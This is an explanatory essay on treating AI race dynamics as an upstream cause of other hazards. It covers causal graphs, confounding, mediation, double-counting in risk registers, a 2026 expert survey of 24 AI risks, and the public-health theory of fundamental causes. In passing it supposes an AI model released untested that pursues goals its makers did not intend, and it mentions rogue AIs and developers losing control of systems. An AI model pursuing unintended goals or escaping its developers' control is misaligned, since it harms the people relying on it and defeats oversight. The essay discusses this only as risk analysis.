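# Race dynamics as an upstream cause in AI risk assessment

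## What it means for a cause to lie upstream of many hazards

In the study of AI risk, race dynamics are situations in which AI developers or states move faster or take fewer precautions because a rival might get ahead. Researchers worry mostly about the consequences, such as a hurried developer releasing a system before it has finished testing it or leaving a valuable model poorly guarded. Yet lists of AI risks, such as a 2026 expert survey of 24 risks, commonly include competition as a separate risk alongside the accidents, thefts and misuses it may bring about. Whether it should be listed separately depends on how it causes harm. Statisticians and epidemiologists have a fairly exact vocabulary for indirect causes, and one small diagram can illustrate most of it.

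### Risk registers

Organisations usually track their risks in a register, a table with one row for each risk. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, gives a typical template. Each row briefly describes something that could go wrong and lists its category, its estimated likelihood and impact, and who is responsible for dealing with it. The organisation multiplies likelihood by impact to get each risk's exposure, then ranks the risks by exposure.

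The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows the same method applied to a whole country. It places 95 risks on a grid, with likelihood and impact each scored from 1 to 5. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood, a 5 to 25% chance over five years, and 5 for impact. The grid lets a minister compare a flood with a cyber attack, which is otherwise hard to do.

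The template has no column for a cause that several risks share. An assessor can include a background condition in the description of one risk, but must repeat it in the next, and nothing links the two entries. The category column groups risks by theme, not by cause. NIST treats the organisation's wider circumstances, including its regulators, partners and internal culture, as "context", an input that is "not directly recorded" in the register.

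British officials met this limit and split their list into acute and chronic risks. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 long-running conditions, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and the growing use of AI. These conditions cause harm directly and also make sudden emergencies more likely and more serious, as climate change does with severe weather. The officials judged that the usual probability scores suit such conditions poorly, so they used scenarios and maps of which risks affect which. This is a precedent for taking upstream conditions off a ranked list. The drawback is that the two documents share no scale, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the next million pounds should go to a chronic risk or an acute one.

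### One developer, two paths

Suppose a developer plans to test a new model for twelve weeks, but learns in the third week that a rival will release a similar one within a month. Competitive pressure, the incentive to trade caution for speed, has increased, so managers cut the testing to five weeks, though nobody at the company has become reckless. The company releases the model without running the tests that would have shown it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

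Meanwhile the security team had planned stricter controls on the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The controls would slow down everybody who works with it, so managers put them off until after the launch. Before then an intruder copies the file. On paper the two stories look like this:

- race dynamics → shortened testing → release of a misaligned system
- race dynamics → weakened security → theft of the model

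The two lines, joined at their shared starting point, form a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Analysts use it to work out what an intervention would change. The events on the right are hazards because they do harm directly. Race dynamics are an upstream cause of both hazards because they change the probability of each through intermediate steps, called mediators, which here are shortened testing and weakened security. Race dynamics are also a common cause because they lead to more than one outcome.

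*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, similarly classes racing as a "risk amplifier" rather than one of the main categories of risk, and describes a separate path from racing into each category. In its account, racing lets dangerous capabilities reach bad actors before security measures are ready, leaves developers less time for alignment research and testing, and spreads AI through critical infrastructure before society has adapted. Its example of the last path is algorithmic trading, which firms adopted for its speed before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, and which contributed to flash crashes. These mechanisms are plausible, but an illustration or two doesn't establish how strong each one is.

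The same survey contains a good example of an effect modifier, a factor that changes how strongly another cause works. Drug companies compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, yet Grey and Segerie find that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive trials and careless firms face enormous liability. The rivalry is still there. Regulation weakens the arrow from rivalry to shortened testing. (Causal graphs handle this awkwardly. The natural drawing is an arrow that points at another arrow, and according to *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* standard graph theory gives such a drawing no meaning.)

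*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024), a tutorial on causal graphs, points out that leaving out an arrow is also a claim. The sketch above has no arrow from testing to theft, though thieves have longer to reach a model that stays in the building for twelve weeks than one that stays for five. It also has no arrow from theft back to race dynamics, though a stolen model might well let a rival catch up and intensify the race. Causal graphs do not allow loops, so an analyst who believes in that feedback has to draw this year's race and next year's as separate factors.

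### Seeing and doing

Finding more incidents in years of intense racing would be weak evidence that racing causes them. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might make rivals hurry and also make the newest models harder to test and more worth stealing. The jump would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two are correlated even if neither affects the other.

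Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the standard notation for distinguishing observation from intervention. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ among cases where $x$ is observed. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ when somebody intervenes to set $x$ from outside. Pearl's example is predicting what would happen if a shop doubled a price. Past sales records are not enough to predict this, because whenever the price was high before, it was high for a reason that may also have affected customers. Pearl adds a third level above seeing and doing, called imagining, which covers questions about what would have happened in a particular case had somebody acted differently, such as those accident investigators ask.

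An intervention on a factor erases every arrow that points into it on the graph and leaves the other arrows in place, an operation that *Causality, mediation and time* describes as surgery. If a treaty fixed the intensity of racing, a jump in capabilities could no longer change that intensity, and any difference in hazards between two levels fixed by the treaty would be the effect of racing.

These invented numbers show how much the results of observation and intervention can differ. Suppose capability jumps occur in half of all years, and developers race in 80% of years with a jump and 20% of years without one. The yearly chance of a serious incident is as follows.

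| | Racing | No racing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 30% | 20% |
| No jump | 15% | 5% |

An observer who simply compares years finds incidents in 27% of racing years and 8% of calm ones, a gap of 19 points. But in either row of the table racing adds only 10. The observer's figure is too high because most racing years are also jump years. To correct it, one weights each row by how often jumps occur overall, which is the formula Pearl gives for a graph of this shape, with $z$ standing for the confounder:

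$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

This yields 22.5% with racing and 12.5% without. Nearly half of the apparent effect belonged to the jumps.

The correction works only for confounders that researchers have identified and measured. Randomly assigning laboratories to race would avoid this problem, but nobody will do that. *Defining the Need for Causal Inference* (Bhavsar, Patzer and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same obstacle in studying how poverty affects organ transplants. Researchers cannot make people poor to see what happens, so they compare poor patients with others who are similar in every other respect. That is possible with thousands of patients, but there are few leading AI developers, and they have all operated during the same period.

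### Total and direct effects

The total effect of racing on a hazard is the change in the hazard's probability when the level of racing changes and everything downstream responds as it normally would. The direct effect is the change that remains when a mediator is held fixed. Which effect an analyst estimates depends on which factors the analyst controls for, meaning keeps equal across the cases being compared.

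Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect being estimated, whereas controlling for a confounder removes a distortion. Suppose a comparison includes only developers who tested for exactly five weeks, some under pressure from a rival and some not. The developers under pressure may look hardly worse, because both groups have the short testing through which the pressure does its damage. If shortened testing is the only path, the estimated effect is zero, however harmful the race.

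This mistake can enlarge an estimated effect, although epidemiologists often assume it can only shrink one. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated data on education and breast cancer. In the simulation, more education raises a woman's risk by 2 percentage points in total, but the estimate rises to 13 after controlling for smoking. Education makes women less likely to smoke, and smoking causes cancer, so the path through smoking is protective. Controlling for smoking removes that path and leaves only the harmful ones. The paper's rule is that, if the cause and the mediator do not interact, the estimate shrinks when the removed path and the remaining paths combined act in the same direction, and grows or even changes sign when they act in opposite directions.

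Racing could easily raise the risk of theft through one path and lower it through another. A developer that fears a rival has reason to postpone tedious security work, but also to keep its weights secret, since the rival might steal them. A study that controlled for secrecy would omit this protective effect and so overestimate how much racing contributes to theft.

Something similar happens, less visibly, when experts fill in a risk register, because the template allows them to score race dynamics in two ways. One expert leaves out the harms that have rows of their own and reports roughly the direct effect, which is close to zero because a race by itself injures nobody. Another scores everything the race leads to, so the damage from a stolen model counts twice, once under theft and once under racing.

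### Coincidence and leverage

One reason to include a common cause explicitly in the model is that it makes hazards more likely to coincide. Bulbulia explains that in a fork, where one factor causes two others, the two outcomes tend to occur together but become independent once the analyst holds the shared cause fixed.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers race in half of all years, and that a misaligned release and a theft each have a 20% chance in a racing year and a 2% chance in a calm one. Each then has an average chance of 11%. An assessor who treats the rows as unrelated multiplies 11% by 11% and expects both events in about 1.2% of years. The correct figure is 2.0%, almost all of it from racing years. A government that could cope with either event but not both at once would therefore plan badly if it relied on the average chance of each.

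The other reason is that acting on a common cause can reduce several hazards at once. If an agreement cut the share of racing years from a half to a quarter, the chance of each hazard would drop from 11% to 6.5%. Better testing would lower only the chance of the first hazard. Whether the agreement is the better choice depends on tractability, meaning how much a given effort can change the factor. A rule that protects testing might be much easier to get than an end to the race.

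Either reason can hold without the other. An earthquake can knock out power and water on the same day, and planners need to know that even though they can't prevent earthquakes. The opposite case matters more for AI. Suppose developers race every year, and two hazards each independently have a 20% chance of occurring in a given year. Both would occur in 4% of years, as expected by chance, so the record would show no correlation between them. Ending the race would still cut the chance of each hazard from 20% to 2%.

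### Accidents, misuse and structure

In AI policy, this way of thinking goes back largely to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 Lawfare article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Most analysts then divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person applies it to bad ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division tends to focus attention only on "the last step in a causal chain", so policymakers look for remedies only there. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful last step likely. They suggest that, with an avalanche, asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

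They describe how AI can alter structure and how structure can alter what people do with AI. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, for example, both would have more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one. Their example of structure affecting the use of AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles.

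That is the first path from the developer's story, with a disabled brake in place of shortened testing. The crash is weaker evidence about competition than it looks, because the engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A single crash cannot show how much fear for their jobs and fear of rivals each contributed.

People soon began to treat "structural" as a third category beside the other two, which caused some confusion. A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues that it is a perspective on any risk, so the Uber crash can be an accident and also have structural causes. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, which is a question about intervention in Pearl's sense.

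There is also a dispute about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter places negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" already implies blame, since people hold Boeing responsible for the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person did wrong. But a structural explanation can still leave individuals at fault. In a causal graph, the engineers' decision to switch off the brake mediates between the pressure on them and the crash, and it is as much a cause as the pressure.

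## A ranked list: the 2026 expert survey of 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do within five years. Competition between developers or states was one of the 24 and ranked near the top. The survey is a useful example of scoring an upstream cause in the same way as the hazards it contributes to.

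### Where the 24 categories came from

The researchers took their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks named by other authors. Several of the researchers had helped build it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe searching academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, following citations to and from those documents, asking those documents' authors for further suggestions, and copying out each risk with its page number. By March 2025 the database had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website for the database, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now gives more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

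The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked the existing classification that best suited their purpose, filed the risks under it, and changed the categories whenever a risk did not fit. After several rounds, they had seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. "Competitive dynamics" and governance failure are both subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm.

Race dynamics account for only 1% of the risks in the database, though 21% of the documents mention them, which is roughly one entry for each of those documents. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks and appears in 33% of the documents, or about six entries each. An author can list hate speech, pornography and incitement to violence separately, but a race is harder to split into separate entries. The small share is therefore weak evidence of how much competition matters, or even of how much other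 authors think it matters.

The repository also has a second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. It doesn't link one risk to another. A document may have described race dynamics as leading to weak security and then to theft, but the database has no field for that sequence.

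### How the experts scored competition

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert scored only the risks they claimed to know about, so the panel for competition had 68 experts. Only nine of the 272 reported working for a frontier AI company.

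For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The third level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 deaths, and the fourth covers up to a million. Catastrophic means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that has no price, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

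A risk's mean severity is the average of the five levels, weighted by probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, which scores 2.55. The average treats every step on the scale as equally large, so a risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and catastrophe. Mean severity is therefore a poor guide to expected deaths or losses, and the column below for the chance of catastrophe is more informative.

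| Risk | Mean severity (business as usual) | Chance of catastrophe (business as usual) | 95% interval | Chance of catastrophe (pragmatic mitigations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
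| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Competition ties for first place on mean severity but is five points behind dangerous capabilities on catastrophe, so the panel that rated it put more weight on the middle of the scale. The intervals overlap so much that the order of these five risks is uncertain.

The absolute numbers need even more caution, partly because the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss is small relative to the world economy. One expert pointed out that losses would reach it if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if AI was making most people better off. The panel also consisted of AI risk specialists, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, though with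 a catastrophe threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition drops by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while their estimate for dangerous capabilities drops from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some risks fall further than others. The experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, they may believe that work on them has already begun, or the risks may have started higher and had more room to fall. The last reason doesn't explain this comparison, because competition started lower and fell by about as many percentage points.

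At least one expert finds racing unusually tractable. This expert wrote that there are "very easy things industry can do" to make a race less intense, and proposed that developers set up a mutual insurance company through which they would police each other and share safety research. The expert was less sure about races between states.

But the scores alone cannot establish this. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so each expert had to imagine a package of measures. They also did not ask which measures would work. The same package applies to all 24 risks. If it includes compulsory testing, developers might race as hard as before but release fewer dangerous systems, and an expert who judges competition by its consequences would then give race dynamics a lower score. In causal-graph terms, the mitigations may have weakened the arrows out of race dynamics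 without reducing race dynamics.

### Missing from the top concerns

In another, simpler question, all 272 experts, whatever their field, could choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Competition was not among the top five, which were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

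Part of the explanation may be that different people answered. The 68 who scored competition had chosen it as a field of expertise, and people often worry most about the subject they study. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that some risks stand out more to outsiders and experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

Racing's role as a cause of other risks may also have affected the vote. Someone who fears racing because it could put powerful weapons into the wrong hands may well use one of three votes on weapons rather than racing. Another expert named competition as a top concern because it is "upstream to many of the risks" in five of the seven domains. Both could agree on how racing leads to other risks and still vote differently, so the vote is weak evidence of how important the panel thinks racing is.

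### The same harm in two rows

The repository defines competitive dynamics as a race for strategic or economic advantage that increases the risk of competitors releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". The definition therefore includes an effect of the race, which the list also covers separately under misalignment, dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness. Experts could count the same damage twice, as they can in a risk register.

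The experts' written comments show that they did not all count harms in the same way. One changed their scores for competition after reading other comments, reasoning that severe scenarios can often be traced back to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. Another included suicides among chatbot users when scoring competition, because it gives companies an incentive to make chatbots that keep people engaged. But an expert scoring a different risk, the loss of human agency, also cited suicides linked to reliance on AI assistants, so the same kind of death raised the scores for both risks.

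An expert who rated the lack of transparency in AI systems gave it only a low chance of harm, reasoning that opacity does hardly any harm "in itself" and that the risks which follow from it capture its consequences better. That is close to scoring a direct effect, whereas the comments on competition describe total effects. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, partly because weak governance causes racing, which helps to produce dangerous systems. On that reasoning, a single bad release could count three times, under governance failure, competition and the failure of the system itself.

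Most of competition's 16.6% probably also appears under other risks, since a race by itself does not kill a million people. Some of it may not. One expert noted that competition over AI could worsen tensions between states, and a war that began that way would not clearly fit any of the 24 risks.

An appendix to the study describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, meaning that the repository's coders put each risk into the single most relevant one. The events themselves can still overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Epidemiologists have ways to correct for the same problem when several causes contribute to one death, but the survey reports each row as the experts scored it.

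Another expert, while scoring the unequal performance of AI across groups, raised the more basic question of whether harm is an absolute amount or a difference from what would have happened otherwise. The expert's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates the function of some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance would not cover, the formula looks much less harmful.

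The alternative to competition is harder to specify. A world without racing might have a single dominant developer, an international consortium, or a dozen companies under one strict regulator. Some of those worlds would be much more dangerous than others, so an expert who imagined a single dominant developer should give competition a lower score than one who imagined a dozen regulated companies.

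*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online summary of the results, names competition between companies or countries as a possible reason why some risks stay above 10% even with mitigations. Yet competition itself falls to 7%. These could both be true if competition contributes to only some of the remaining catastrophes. Or the experts who scored the other risks may have imagined a fiercer race than the 68 who scored competition.

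### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to use the table to infer how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe by 2030. They did not ask for a joint probability, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated. The published figures set only very wide limits on this likelihood.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be:

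$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Using the actual figures for the five risks in the table raises this to about 91%.

Now suppose instead that the catastrophes always coincide, so that none of the others happens unless dangerous capabilities also cause one. The chance of at least one is then just the chance of the likeliest, 21.5%. For any set of events with probabilities $p_i$, the general limits are:

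$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \sum_i p_i\right)$$

The 18 probabilities add up to 220% or more, so the upper limit on the chance that at least one of these events happens is 100%. The table is consistent with any chance from about one in five to certainty.

That sum also means that catastrophe would occur under at least 2.2 of the 18 headings on average, however strongly the risks are correlated. But the correlation makes a considerable difference to how we should prepare. If the risks are independent, catastrophe is almost inevitable, but typically under only two or three headings. If they coincide as much as possible, four futures in five have no catastrophe, and the fifth has catastrophe under about ten headings. These need not be ten separate disasters, because one bioweapon can count under two headings.

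If the risks share a cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be somewhere in between. Suppose the next five years are equally likely to bring a hard race or a restrained one. Each of the 18 risks has a 19% chance of catastrophe in a hard race and a 1% chance in a restrained one, and they are otherwise independent. Each risk still has an average chance of 10%, so the survey scores would be the same as before. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 98% in the hard race and 17% in the restrained one, or 57% overall.

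In this invented world, eliminating any one of the 18 hazards would lower the 57% by less than a percentage point, while ruling out the hard race would lower it to 17%. The example favors upstream action because it makes the race responsible for nearly all the danger and ignores how hard the race would be to stop. But a ranked list doesn't show whether the real world is like this one.

Saeri and colleagues could have narrowed the range by asking each expert for the overall chance of a catastrophe, with and without an intense race. But they wanted people to score only the risks they knew well, and nobody is an expert on all 24.

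### Other places to put competition

Some other surveys of AI risk classify competition differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (2023), has four categories: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These are sources of danger rather than types of damage, so the race is at least grouped with other causes. It is also far more prominent as one of four categories than as one of 24. The categories still overlap, however. A company that rushes a system to market and loses control of it would fit under both the AI race and rogue AIs, and quite possibly under organisational risks too.

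Grey and Segerie treat racing as an amplifier, so they don't rank it against risks such as bioweapons. But some of the overlap they removed from the main list reappears among their five amplifiers. They list race dynamics beside accidents, indifference, unpredictability and collective action problems, and a race to cut corners is itself a collective action problem.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats pressure to put speed before caution as one of the obstacles to managing them. Classifying competition as an obstacle makes sense if it mainly weakens safeguards, but less sense if racing also creates dangers of its own, for instance by encouraging a state to deploy autonomous weapons before a rival does.

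None of these three formats gives competition a score. They avoid double-counting harm only because they do not quantify it, so an official dividing a budget would learn that racing matters but not how much. An analyst who wants both the causal links and the numbers needs a causal model.

### What lists do well

A long list still helps anyone building such a model avoid leaving hazards out. Slattery and colleagues found that the average document in their repository covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 19. An analyst who drew a causal graph from memory would probably do no better, and any hazard missing from the graph would appear unaffected by racing.

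A list also gives people a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues began their work because existing classifications used the same words, such as "privacy", for different things. A regulator and a developer who both use the repository's definition of a risk will be talking about the same thing, even if they disagree about it.

The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk. For nearly all 24, they gave the highest ratings, 4 or 5 out of 5, to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). They judged users and the wider public to be much less responsible but the most vulnerable. These ratings are useful in practice for a hazard such as model theft, because the developer that holds the model can protect it.

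It is less clear what a responsible developer should do about competition. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal contribution to the harm. A developer in a race contributes to it and may well have an obligation to help end it, but may have little ability to do so alone. One expert concluded that only governance actors can defuse a race efficiently, especially one between countries.

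Saeri and colleagues add that governments may not be a reliable safeguard. The pressure that discourages developers from being cautious also encourages them to lobby for weaker regulation, so developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could both fail for the same reason. This argument appears in the study's discussion because the rating scales could not capture a common cause.

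## Poverty and disease: the theory of fundamental causes

Public health researchers have argued about upstream causes for half a century, with far more data than anyone studying AI. They took the word "upstream" from a 1975 essay by the medical sociologist John McKinlay, who retold a story from a colleague, Irving Zola. A doctor by a fast river hears a drowning man cry out, pulls him to shore and revives him, then hears another cry. The doctor is too busy rescuing people to find out "who the hell is upstream pushing them all in".

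Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?* that most of McKinlay's essay concerns the companies he blamed for pushing people into the river. He called them "manufacturers of illness", and his main example was the food industry. Later writers often have people fall in instead, which leaves out whoever pushed them.

The story makes prevention look obviously better than rescue, but it doesn't explain why the doctor couldn't just string a net across the river. Link and Phelan (1995) offered an answer in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*. They argued that some upstream causes keep producing harm in new ways, so blocking the current one works only for a while.

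### A failed prediction from 1964

In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that lower-class Americans were no longer more likely than anyone else to develop disease. Nineteenth-century doctors had blamed the ill health of the poor on bad housing, sanitation and working conditions. Sanitation had since improved and mass immunisation was under way, so most of the known ways that poverty led to disease were disappearing. It was therefore reasonable to expect the effect of poverty on disease to disappear too.

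Link and Phelan cite studies in which the gap in health between social classes persisted or widened because new mediators had replaced the old ones. Before the 1960s, for example, there was no evidence that poor people smoked more than rich people. As the dangers became known, better-off people were less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. They also changed their diet and exercise more readily, and the gap in heart disease grew.

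Link and Phelan concluded that social status is a "fundamental cause" of disease. Such a cause affects many diseases through many risk factors. It involves access to resources, such as money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections, that people can use to avoid illness or limit its consequences. Its link with disease persists over time, with new mechanisms replacing old ones, because these resources help against almost any threat. In an example from Phelan and Link (2015), a person with greater resources can more easily avoid high-risk areas during a cholera outbreak, and can also live healthily and get the best treatment for heart disease.

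The argument is easier to follow as a sum. If risk factors act separately, the gap $G$ in death rates between poor and better-off people is

$$G = \sum_i d_i h_i$$

where $d_i$ is how much more common risk factor $i$ is among the poor, and $h_i$ is how much it raises the death rate of anyone exposed to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dirty water adds 10 deaths a year per 1,000 people who drink it, and that 80% of the poor and 20% of the better-off do. Smoking adds 8 deaths per 1,000 smokers, and 60% of both groups smoke. A city then cleans up its water, and later all but 10% of the better-off give up smoking.

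| Yearly deaths per 1,000 from the two causes | Better-off | Poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty water, equal smoking | 6.8 | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| Clean water, equal smoking | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Clean water, better-off mostly quit | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Kadushin expected the second row, but the third is closer to what happened. Smoking was just as deadly all along, but it added nothing to the gap until better-off people stopped. In the formula, $d$ rose for smoking while $h$ stayed the same. With AIDS, $h$ rose, because injecting drugs was already more common among poor people and the arrival of HIV made it much more dangerous.

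An ordinary list of risk factors also implies that removing only one of them will leave some of the health gap between rich and poor. Link and Phelan make the stronger claim that the other factors will then contribute more to the gap, because people with resources use those resources against whatever dangers are known at the time. They add that if no new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments appeared, blocking each mechanism would shrink the gap "in lockstep". A convincing test therefore has to follow the gap over time, as mechanisms appear and disappear.

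This also limits what researchers can conclude from a statistical model. They may find that smoking, diet and exercise account for all of today's gap, but equalising all three might not close it for good. Attributable fractions, which estimate how much of a harm would disappear without a given cause, have the same limitation when used as long-range forecasts.

The table also gives advocates of upstream action a reason for caution. From the first row to the last, the death rate of the poor falls by more than 60%, even though the gap between the two groups shrinks by only a third and the ratio of their death rates rises from about 2 to 6. Fundamental cause theory explains why inequality persists, not how many people die, and Link and Phelan accept that addressing individual risk factors can improve public health.

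### Which way the causation runs

The theory depends on poverty causing disease, but illness also makes people poor. One way to separate the two effects is to study misfortunes that a person's health could not have caused, such as a plant closure. Link and Phelan describe a comparison of car workers whose plant had closed, workers who expected to lose their jobs, and workers whose plant stayed open. The mental health of those laid off was more likely to suffer, especially if they were poor or belonged to a minority.

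Whether low status causes a disease or the disease lowers status can differ from one disease to another. In a large study in Israel, which Link and Phelan also cite, low status seemed to do more to cause depression in women than depression did to lower their status. For schizophrenia, the evidence favoured the reverse. A causal diagram with a single arrow from poverty to "disease" would hide that difference.

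### Treatable deaths in Scotland

If resources protect people by helping them avoid preventable deaths, status should matter most for those deaths and least for the ones nobody knows how to prevent. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* (McMinn, Seaman and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this prediction using linked census and death records for about 5% of the Scottish population. Of the 22,757 deaths between the ages of 35 and 74 from 1991 to 2010, it classed 5,964 as "amenable", meaning that timely and effective healthcare could have prevented them.

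Their measure of inequality is roughly the death rate at the very bottom of the social scale divided by the rate at the very top, estimated from everyone in between as well. A value of 1 means no inequality, and 2 means that the death rate at the bottom is double. These are the results for 2001 to 2010, with "social connection" meaning whether a person lived with a spouse or partner:

| Measure of status | Amenable deaths | Other deaths |
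|---|---|---|
| Occupational class, men | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Occupational class, women | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Education, men | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Education, women | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Social connection, men | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Social connection, women | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Inequality was larger for amenable deaths in three rows and smaller in the other three, and the confidence intervals overlap in every row. This is not the pattern the theory predicts. McMinn and colleagues conclude that their results are not enough to support all four parts of the theory.

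The test, however, did not separate preventable from unpreventable deaths very well. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, went into the "other" column because experts disagree about how often healthcare can prevent these deaths. But people can lower their risk by not smoking and by eating well, so the comparison group contained many deaths that resources help to avoid. McMinn and colleagues cite much better evidence for the theory, from a study of 19 European countries that separated the two kinds of prevention. Relative inequality was largest for causes of death that people can avoid by changing their behaviour, smaller for those that healthcare or injury prevention can avert, and smallest for those that nobody can prevent.

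The Scottish figures for change over time are mixed. Among men, inequality in deaths from all causes rose from 1.9 in the 1990s to 2.9 in the 2000s when measured by occupational class, but fell slightly, from 3.7 to 3.3, when measured by education. Class is the less reliable measure because the researchers could not assign a class to people outside the workforce, which excluded about a third of the men's deaths.

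Scotland may also offer an example of replacement. In *Cause-specific inequalities in mortality in Scotland*, Leyland, Dundas and colleagues (2007) compared death records from the early 1980s and the early 2000s. Death rates had fallen substantially overall but risen among men aged 15 to 44, with suicide, alcohol and drugs accounting for most of the change at those ages. The growth of new causes of death as old ones receded helps to explain a persistent gap only if the new deaths rose faster among the poor.

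### Monks with the same food and the same doctors

McMinn and colleagues suggested that researchers look for a population in which status makes no difference to amenable deaths, and work out what stops people there from using their advantages. Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, studied a group that comes close. Padres have university degrees and often run the monastery. Brothers mostly have less education and work as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Outside the monastery their lives would be very different, but as monks they share the same housing, eat similar food, have equal access to medical care and don't have to worry about money.

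Schmitz and colleagues studied the survival of 2,421 German monks from age 30. They divided the monks into six groups by date of birth, from 1840 to 1959, and compared padres with brothers. Survival did not differ significantly between the two in any group. In the general population, life expectancy at birth typically differs by 5 to 10 years between people of high and low status.

We can learn little from the oldest and youngest groups. The oldest had only 58 monks, and its padres lived 6.5 years longer on average than its brothers, a large difference that could still be due to chance. In the youngest group, only 18 monks had died. But the four groups in between had nearly 1,600 deaths, and in each the brothers' average age at death was slightly higher than the padres'.

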